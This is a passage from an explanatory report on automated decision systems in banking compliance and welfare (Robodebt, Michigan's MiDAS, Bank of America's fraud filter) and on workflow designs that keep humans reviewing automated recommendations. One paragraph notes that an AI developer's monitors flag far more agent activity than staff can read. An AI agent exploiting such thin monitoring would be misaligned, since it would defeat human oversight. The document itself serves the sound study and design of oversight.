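In 2011 a fraudster used fake contracts and invoices to move about $1 billion of Iranian money out of accounts in South Korea, in breach of US sanctions. Some of the payments went through a bank's New York branch, which failed to detect and report them promptly. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay US federal and state authorities $86 million.

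Software would not have detected that the invoices were false, but it could have checked every payment on the day it arrived and flagged large transfers by a company with no history of sending them. One person reading payments in order will eventually fall behind, and important payments then wait as long as routine ones to be reviewed. Automating this step would have let the officer, the only person at the branch with trained judgement, spend that time asking to see the goods or calling the supposed suppliers.

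### A fraud filter on benefit cards

Bank of America has also made the opposite error, treating honest people as criminals. During the pandemic, several US states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards issued by the bank. Criminals targeted the cards, and customers reported many payments they had not made. US law requires a bank to investigate such a claim before rejecting it.

In autumn 2020 the bank replaced those investigations with an automated filter. If a claim or account matched one of a few simple signs of fraud, the bank could deny the claim and freeze the account without anyone investigating. This saved the bank from having to investigate a surge of claims and limited what it paid out. But someone whose card had been cloned could look much like someone making a false claim. Many people who had just lost their jobs could not get their benefits and spent hours trying to reach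 the bank by phone.

In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, and the OCC fined the bank a total of $225 million. The bank also had to repay the money that the filter had wrongly withheld and compensate customers for the harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen. The CFPB expected repayments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million* explains that customers who thought they were owed more could ask for an individual review. The remedy therefore brought back the individual examination that the filter had replaced, at a much higher cost.

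Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, reports that the OCC ended its order on the cards in June 2026. Four months later it fined the same bank for investigating too few suspicious customers. The filter had run for less than two years before regulators acted, whereas the 20-point threshold was in place for almost six years of the period FinCEN examined. Cardholders who couldn't buy food complained to their representatives and the press, but nobody complained about laundering cases that Event Processor had not opened.

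### Robodebt

Complaints don't always stop a bad system quickly. Australians who receive certain benefits must report their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds a figure for each person's annual earnings. When the two records didn't match, benefits agency staff used to investigate, often by contacting the employer or asking for payslips.

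The scheme that became known as Robodebt began as a trial in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It automated most of the work of checking welfare recipients' income. Software compared each person's annual income with the fortnightly income they had reported and asked them to explain any difference online. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply the records, the software divided the annual income equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt. The government expected to save more than A$1 billion, partly because each inquiry now took almost no employee time. The number of notices reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

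Suppose a cleaner earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The software divides her annual income of A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights and treats A$500 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits. The division is correct, but it relies on the false assumption that she earned the same amount all year, which a single payslip would disprove. People with irregular work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, were also the most likely to receive a false debt.

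Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. Staff had sometimes used averages before, but the software turned this error from an occasional shortcut into the normal procedure. It also shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the people it said owed money, who had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to show that they didn't.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging alone was invalid, and stopped raising debts on that basis. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. A class action established that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in 2023. It heard from mothers whose sons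 had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake when its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state wanted to process claims more cheaply with fewer staff and recover more money from people who had cheated. Until August 2015, the system could determine that a claimant had committed fraud without any employee examining the case.

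Employers in Michigan report wages by the quarter, while people claim unemployment benefits by the week. The state's MiDAS system sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. If someone earned $3,900 in the first three weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, the system could treat this as $300 a week for the whole quarter, including weeks when the person had truthfully reported no pay. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record fraud. The claimant might then have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

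Fraud requires intent, so the agency was letting software judge a person's intent from an average and a missing reply. Michigan and Australia both treated a failure to reply as evidence. An employee who had to sign each finding might have asked whether the claimant had ever received the letter.

Michigan's own figures give separate error rates for cases that software decided alone and cases that involved staff, which is rare in this field. A state review covered 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

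| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong. Cases involving staff did much better, but the agency still had to overturn nearly half of them, which would be unacceptable in any human process. The comparison is also imperfect because the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so they may have received easier or harder ones. The figures support two limited conclusions, that removing the employee coincided with far more false accusations and that the staff involvement the agency did provide was inadequate.

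The agency stopped relying on software alone to make fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement. By then, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### Limits of enforcement records

Enforcement records are a poor guide to how often automation fails. Regulators don't publish orders about thresholds that work, so the record would look the same whether one bank in 50 had a badly set threshold or most of them did. Estimating the rate would require below-threshold results from banks that have not been penalised, which banks keep private. Bank of America's yield of 38 to 45 per cent is alarming, but nobody outside the industry knows the normal figure.

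Without a comparison group, it is also difficult to separate causes. Bank of America had bad weights, too few investigators, poor training and a sales team that could resist closing an account. Even so, the sequence of events rules out some explanations. Hiring 750 people in 2020 would not have helped with cases that Event Processor never opened, and opening more cases in 2024 didn't help enough while alerts had no investigator. Even doing both might not have been enough, because some of the activity linked to Chinese money-laundering networks went through after the bank had lowered its thresholds.

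Settlements add further problems because the two sides negotiate what the documents will contain. A bank may accept a harsh description in return for an end to the investigation, and a regulator has reason to include the facts that best justify the penalty. Merrill Lynch made no admissions. Bank of America admitted acting "willfully", but in a civil case under the Bank Secrecy Act this requires only reckless disregard or wilful blindness, so the admission doesn't establish that anyone at the bank knew they were breaking the law.

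Much of the public discussion comes from law firms that advise clients on how to avoid similar penalties. Crowley and Priamursky, for example, write their lessons for private investment funds considering AI.

The outcomes that regulators count are also imperfect. An SAR records a suspicion, so the $5 billion in late reports doesn't represent proven crime, as IBTimes UK warns. Investigators who fear criticism may report doubtful cases to be safe, which would raise the yield below a threshold even if laundering hasn't increased. Errors are easier to establish in the benefits cases, because a payslip can prove that a debt never existed. A royal commission can also question ministers and officials in public, so its account of why a government adopted a system is better evidence than a negotiated order.

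Finally, software leaves better evidence of its mistakes than people do. Bank of America could lower a threshold and count the reports it had missed because Event Processor had stored the alerts and their scores. Michigan could review every finding for the same reason. When a compliance officer reviewing payments by hand overlooks a suspicious one, there is usually no score to recalculate and no record that the officer saw it. Manual failures like the one at the Industrial Bank of Korea are therefore probably more common than the public record shows.

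## Workflow designs that keep people in the decision

A firm needs a workflow that gives people fewer cases and more influence over each one. Going back to reviewing everything by hand would bring back mistakes that leave no record. Researchers have tested some ways of designing such a workflow, though hardly ever on compliance staff. Others are recommendations from regulators and practitioners, or precautions based on past failures.

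| Design | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software gathers, a person decides | Reviewers follow the software's suggestion | Some experimental support |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Reviewers anchor on the software's answer | Tested, with mixed results |
| Prompts that force reasoning | Reviewers accept advice without thinking | Tested, with mixed results |
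| Planted test cases | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch | Routine in airport security |
| Below-threshold sampling | Software sets aside reportable cases unseen | Sound statistics, and some banks do it |
| Approval triggers | Serious actions take effect without review | Mostly recommended |
| Expiry dates on suppression rules | An old clearance hides a new crime | Recommended |
| Caseload limits | Reviewers lack time to read the file | Recommended |
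| Regular manual practice | Reviewers lose their skill | Recommended, with some support from aviation |
| Independent approval of thresholds | The staffing budget determines what gets investigated | Recommended after enforcement cases |
| A route to contest decisions | Affected people can't correct a mistake | Sometimes a legal duty, but rarely tested |

### Which cases reach a person

Software can gather the evidence and leave the decision to a person. In Marek's case, it would collect his payment records, his earlier alerts and any public record of a house sale in his mother's name, without adding a score or a suggested outcome. If gathering takes 40 minutes and deciding takes three, as supposed earlier, the bank still saves most of the time.

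*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for leaving out the suggestion. On 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence, seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5 points when it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this imbalance.

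If software will act as well as gather information, the firm needs approval triggers, which are rules that halt the workflow until a person approves the action. Pan, in The Business Times, lists the relevant factors as customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. For example, he says a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while assembling documents may not.

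A trigger based on amount is the easiest to write and to evade. If a bank required approval for single payments above $25,000, none of Marek's four transfers would need it. To catch them, the trigger has to add up a customer's payments over several days, which in his case gives $48,000.

When an action needs human review because it is irreversible, the review has to happen before the action. A bank can release a payment it has held for a day, but it may never recover money that has reached an account in Poland and been transferred again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so they have to oversee costly or irreversible actions while the agent is working. A weekly check of completed account closures would find mistakes only after customers had lost their accounts.

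Novelty is harder to define. A firm might require approval when a case looks unlike earlier ones, or for the first few weeks after a supplier changes its model. But software can recognise novelty only in the data it holds, and a criminal with a new cover story may produce a familiar pattern of payments. The list of triggers will also be incomplete. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper on software engineering, point out that a firm may realise it wants human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Someone should therefore revise the list whenever a case reveals a missing trigger.

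Medicine has long used disagreement to trigger further review. In routine breast screening, two radiologists typically read each image independently, and arbitration settles any disagreement, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. A bank could do the same with two programs, or with a program and an analyst.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows why two programs can be better than one. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. He didn't measure false positives, so a bank can't tell from his results how many extra cases its analysts would have to settle. In all seven errors that every system missed, he had deleted information from a paper. Krentsel and colleagues similarly warn that extra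 AI reviewers don't remove a risk if they all work from the same incomplete material. Two programs that read Marek's payments without knowing about his mother's death may well both conclude that he is a mule.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Each trigger adds cases to a queue, and people may not be able to keep up. AI companies already have this problem with their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic, whose monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff read about 50. According to the paper, such volumes force reviewers to either approve work without proper scrutiny or pass the review to more agents.

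A bank can also change what it asks people to approve. The card fraud team described by the FSB approves detection rules, each of which affects thousands of payments. Some steps need no approval. In an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dinstein and Kim suggest that a chatbot that helps customers find a form needs only periodic checks, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person in the loop.

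Before switching on a trigger, the bank should run it on last year's cases and count how many it selects. If it selects 400 cases a month and each takes 20 minutes to review, the bank needs about one more analyst. The software's accuracy is a poor guide to this workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 cases.

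If the queue still grows, the bank can legitimately hire more analysts, slow the software down, or relax a trigger and record which risks it is accepting. It could instead leave analysts to clear the queue by reading less, but nobody has to approve that choice, and the case records will still show a human decision.

### Suppression rules that expire

A suppression rule needs an end date because the facts that justified it can change. The rule that muted alerts on Marek's account for a year could run for 90 days instead. It should also list the recipients it covers, so a payment to a fifth person raises an alert the next day.

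A bank with 2,000 suppression rules, each needing a five-minute check, would spend about 670 hours a year renewing them every 90 days, compared with about 170 hours renewing them annually. The bank could save time by setting short renewal periods only for high-risk customers. If nobody renews a rule, the alerts it suppressed should return automatically. *Merrill Lynch fined $7.5m*, by the compliance training company VinciWorks, recommends sign-off, evidence and review dates for decisions to suppress alerts. This is sensible, but no experiment shows which expiry period works best.

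### Sampling below the threshold

The firm needs to sample cases that no trigger selects, a practice called below-threshold sampling. Investigators should examine these cases fully, ideally without knowing which ones come from the sample.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 unexamined groups of alerts, investigates 300 at random and finds nothing reportable. If 1 per cent of all the groups were reportable, each draw would have a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, so the chance of finding none in 300 would be:

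0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent

The bank can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the groups are reportable. But 1 per cent of 100,000 is 1,000, so even a clean sample is compatible with about 1,000 missed cases. At the illustrative cost of $50,000 per miss, those cases would cost $50 million.

Dividing 3 by the size of a sample with no reportable cases gives roughly the same upper bound. To lower the bound to 0.125 per cent, the cut-off in the earlier cost example, the bank would need to find no reportable cases in a sample of about 2,400. Investigating them at 20 minutes each would take 800 hours, compared with 100 hours for the sample of 300. The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every reportable case. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the upper bound for the sample of 300 rises to about 1.25 per cent, or 1,250 missed cases.

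Much smaller samples can reveal a serious fault. At Bank of America, between 38 and 45 per cent of the groups just below the cut-off led to reports, so 20 random groups from that band would probably have produced seven to nine reports. But if such a band held 1,000 of the 100,000 groups, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about three of them. A bank should therefore sample heavily just below the threshold and more lightly elsewhere, then weight the results to estimate the total.

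Reviewing cases that software didn't flag also makes the workflow less dependent on the software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefits. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target if the AI detected every error it was assumed to be able to detect, and 17 did if it detected 60 per cent of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 and 25 jurisdictions met the target, respectively. However, flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct remained. A bank should therefore also review a sample of the alerts its analysts have closed.

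A sample is useful only if somebody acts on the results. According to VinciWorks' account of the SEC order against Merrill Lynch, some groups below the 20-point threshold had a higher estimated rate of reportable cases than groups at or above it. If a bank finds this, lowering the threshold is only part of the remedy, because the points rank customers in the wrong order. VinciWorks recommends giving each finding an owner and a deadline, and limiting who may accept the risk of leaving a known weakness in place.

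### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Once a case reaches an analyst, the workflow can hide the software's answer until the analyst has recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

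When the AI flagged a finding, the first group's diagnoses agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had judged first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent compared with 62) but less often when it was right (94 per cent compared with 96). Their overall accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 91 for the other group and 94 for the AI alone. With so few participants, most of these gaps could be due to chance.

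The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5 per cent of those that differed from the AI's. They avoided anchoring on the AI but seem to have anchored on their own first diagnoses. A bank that uses this design should therefore send disagreements to a second analyst, preferably without saying which answer came from the software, so that the software's advice isn't simply ignored.

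Judging first took no longer in this experiment, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide for radiologists, cites several studies in which readers were faster with the software's results on screen than when they checked them afterwards, and performed only slightly worse. Banks should therefore expect judging first to take some extra time. The design makes most sense where an analyst can find information the software doesn't have. When the task is comparing company names, people may only add errors, so there is little reason to use it.

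### Prompts that force reasoning

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these steps on 199 online participants, who had to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

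When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of participants who identified the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent, but people without AI reached 49 per cent on the same meals. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs did not significantly raise the share, which was 57 per cent compared with 56. Participants also found these systems more complex. A bank might still accept such a design if the errors it avoids cost far more than the ones it adds.

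Later tests are less encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's advice, but people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. For *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people write support answers with AI help. Forcing functions improved the quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented facts. People often added the AI's text to their own correct answer even when the two conflicted. An analyst who did this would produce a case file with two incompatible reasons for one decision.

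Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to check AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Some were prompted to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some to do both, while a control group had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. However, it did significantly better than only the "what if" question, and none of the prompts did significantly better than the control. In a regression that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was even associated with less accurate feedback than the control. These conflicting results don't justify making such a question a mandatory field in every case file.

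If a bank does try a prompt, it could ask analysts, "What fact would make this payment innocent, and where did you look for it?" To answer, they would at least have to look beyond the software's file. The bank should introduce the prompt for half its analysts first and compare how many errors each half catches, because analysts can soon start pasting the same answer into every case.

### Override rates and planted cases

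Firms often judge oversight by the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate can mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose Ana and Ben each review 1,000 recommendations and correctly reject ten, so both have an override rate of 1 per cent. Ana's software made only those ten mistakes, so she caught them all, while Ben's made 100, so he missed 90.

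Planted test cases show the difference between Ana and Ben, who each found ten real errors. The bank adds 50 recommendations it knows are wrong to each queue. Ana rejects 48 and Ben rejects five, so their catch rates are 96 and 10 per cent. Dividing the ten real errors by each catch rate gives an estimate of about ten real errors in Ana's queue and 100 in Ben's. The bank can therefore estimate how many errors the software makes as well as how many each reviewer catches, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

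A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the bank also has to check how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations. Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the AI's advice helps with this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if a person's initial decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. If the two differ, the final decision shows whether the person switched to the AI's advice, and investigation can show whether that choice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who accept everything from an accurate system may seem to rely on it well when they are merely complying.

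Airports have used planted cases on a large scale. Their software projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether security officers notice them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require this and that it also identifies officers who miss too many of the images. But some images look unrealistic, and an officer who learns to recognise the fakes may score well without being good at finding real threats.

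A bank could build its planted cases from old investigations with known outcomes, changing names, dates and amounts. Some should lack a document that a careful analyst would ask for, since every system in Litvak's test failed to notice omissions. The workflow must intercept these cases before anyone files a false SAR or freezes a real account.

The added work is moderate. If one case in 50 is planted, an analyst who handles 360 cases a month will see about seven planted ones, and a team of 20 will see about 144. A month of results is therefore enough to measure a team catch rate of 80 per cent to within about seven percentage points, but a useful estimate for an individual analyst would take most of a year.

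Planting test cases doesn't necessarily make reviewers better. People miss far more targets when targets are rare, a problem that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of real targets people find, over double screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried in earlier research. Of these, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

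If a miss costs $50,000 and reviewing a false alarm costs $50, a bank could accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It could start each week by giving analysts ten practice alerts, several of them reportable, and then showing them the answers. The bank should be much more careful with account freezes, where a false alarm may leave somebody unable to buy food.

### Time to read and evidence to check

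The bank should base its caseload limit on how long a proper review takes. At 20 minutes per file, the limit would be the earlier figure of 18 a day. The bank should measure review time by observing careful reviews, because the current average includes any files that analysts skim. Cases above the limit should wait in a queue that managers can see, with the highest risks first.

Limiting alerts per analyst delays reviews, and payments can leave an account while its alert waits. Researchers have little direct evidence on the right number. A bank could test this by comparing the share of planted cases its analysts catch on days with 12, 18 and 30 alerts. A compulsory timer is a weaker measure because an analyst can wait it out without examining the case. The 30-second wait was one of the designs that helped Buçinca's participants notice wrong advice, but forcing people to respond more slowly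 did not help them find rare targets.

Time helps only if the analyst can also reach the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors when it was allowed one lookup in a company's accounts, and all of them when it was allowed nine. The test used software, not people, but an analyst who can't open the accounts would have no better way to find a wrong figure in a well-written brief.

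People don't always use the access they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Each recommendation should therefore link to the original records, and the analyst should be free to look beyond them. Calls to customers take time and can alert a criminal, so the bank needs rules on what analysts may ask.

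### Power to override and to stop

A bank should require analysts to give a reason whether they accept or reject the software's recommendation, and count neither decision towards a speed target, so that it doesn't penalise those who override the software. The reviewer also needs the right expertise. Dinstein and Kim advise firms to decide what the oversight is for before choosing who does it, because checking accuracy requires knowledge of the subject and checking legal duties requires knowledge of the law.

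Someone must also be able to stop the system, and the firm has to decide beforehand what stopping it involves. Switching off a bank's transaction monitoring would leave every payment unwatched. A safer stop would suspend automatic closures while alerts continue, or restore the previous version of the model. The person on duty should be able to do this immediately, without committee approval, when results from a sample or a set of planted cases fall outside a limit set in advance. A false alarm would create a temporary backlog, so the bank should rehearse the procedure and know how many staff it would need.

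Someone who doesn't control the staffing budget should approve thresholds. The compliance officer proposes a threshold based on the sampling results, and the operations manager calculates how many investigators it requires. If the budget doesn't cover them, senior management must provide the money or sign a statement of how many reportable cases it expects to miss. An approver who doesn't pay for investigations may ask for too many, so the final decision should include both the number of investigators required and the expected number of missed cases. The support for this separation comes from enforcement cases such as Bank of America's, and no experiment has compared banks with and without it.

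### Keeping reviewers in practice

An alert team can easily adopt Bainbridge's suggestion of regular manual work. One day a month, each analyst could work from raw alerts, including ones the software would close, with scores and summaries hidden. For a team of 20, this takes the time of about one full-time employee. The bank can recover part of that time by using the below-threshold sample as practice material, since somebody has to investigate those cases anyway.

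Aviation offers some evidence about which skills to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. For an analyst, the equivalent skill is forming a theory of why the money moved, which practice in operating the case system wouldn't exercise.

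### Who takes the blame

All these measures put more responsibility on reviewers, which adds to Green's concern that they may take the blame for a faulty system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

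An analyst with 72 seconds per file is in that position. If Marek turns out to be a mule, the record will show the analyst's name beside the approval, but not the name of the manager who set the caseload. Planted cases could make this worse if the bank uses them only to discipline people.

The results can also protect analysts. If 18 of 20 miss the same planted case, the likely cause is the screen, the training or the workload, and the manager responsible for them should be accountable. If only one analyst misses what colleagues catch, that person may need help. Each case record should show what information the analyst had, how long the queue was and whether they could contact the customer. The bank should also name who is responsible for the threshold and the caseload. A bank that isn't willing to give a reviewer enough time and authority should record the decision as automated. This would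 be more honest, and might require the bank to meet the legal duties that apply to automated decisions.

### A way to contest the decision

The people affected often have the information missing from their case. Marek's sister, for example, could send her bank the papers from the house sale. To make an appeal useful, the bank should tell her which facts mattered, contact her through a channel she uses, and give the case to someone who did not make the first decision. Where the law allows, it should delay closing her account until that person has answered. Michigan's claimants also had a right to reply, but many had no real chance to use it.

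If 2 per cent of 5,000 customers object and each review takes two hours, the bank needs 200 hours for reviews. It also learns from them which rules produce the most reversals. Where secrecy rules prevent the bank from giving reasons, it should review the case more thoroughly before deciding.

A bank should also reopen a random sample of the refusals and closures that nobody contested. People may leave a wrong decision unchallenged because they don't understand the letter, lack documents or open an account elsewhere.
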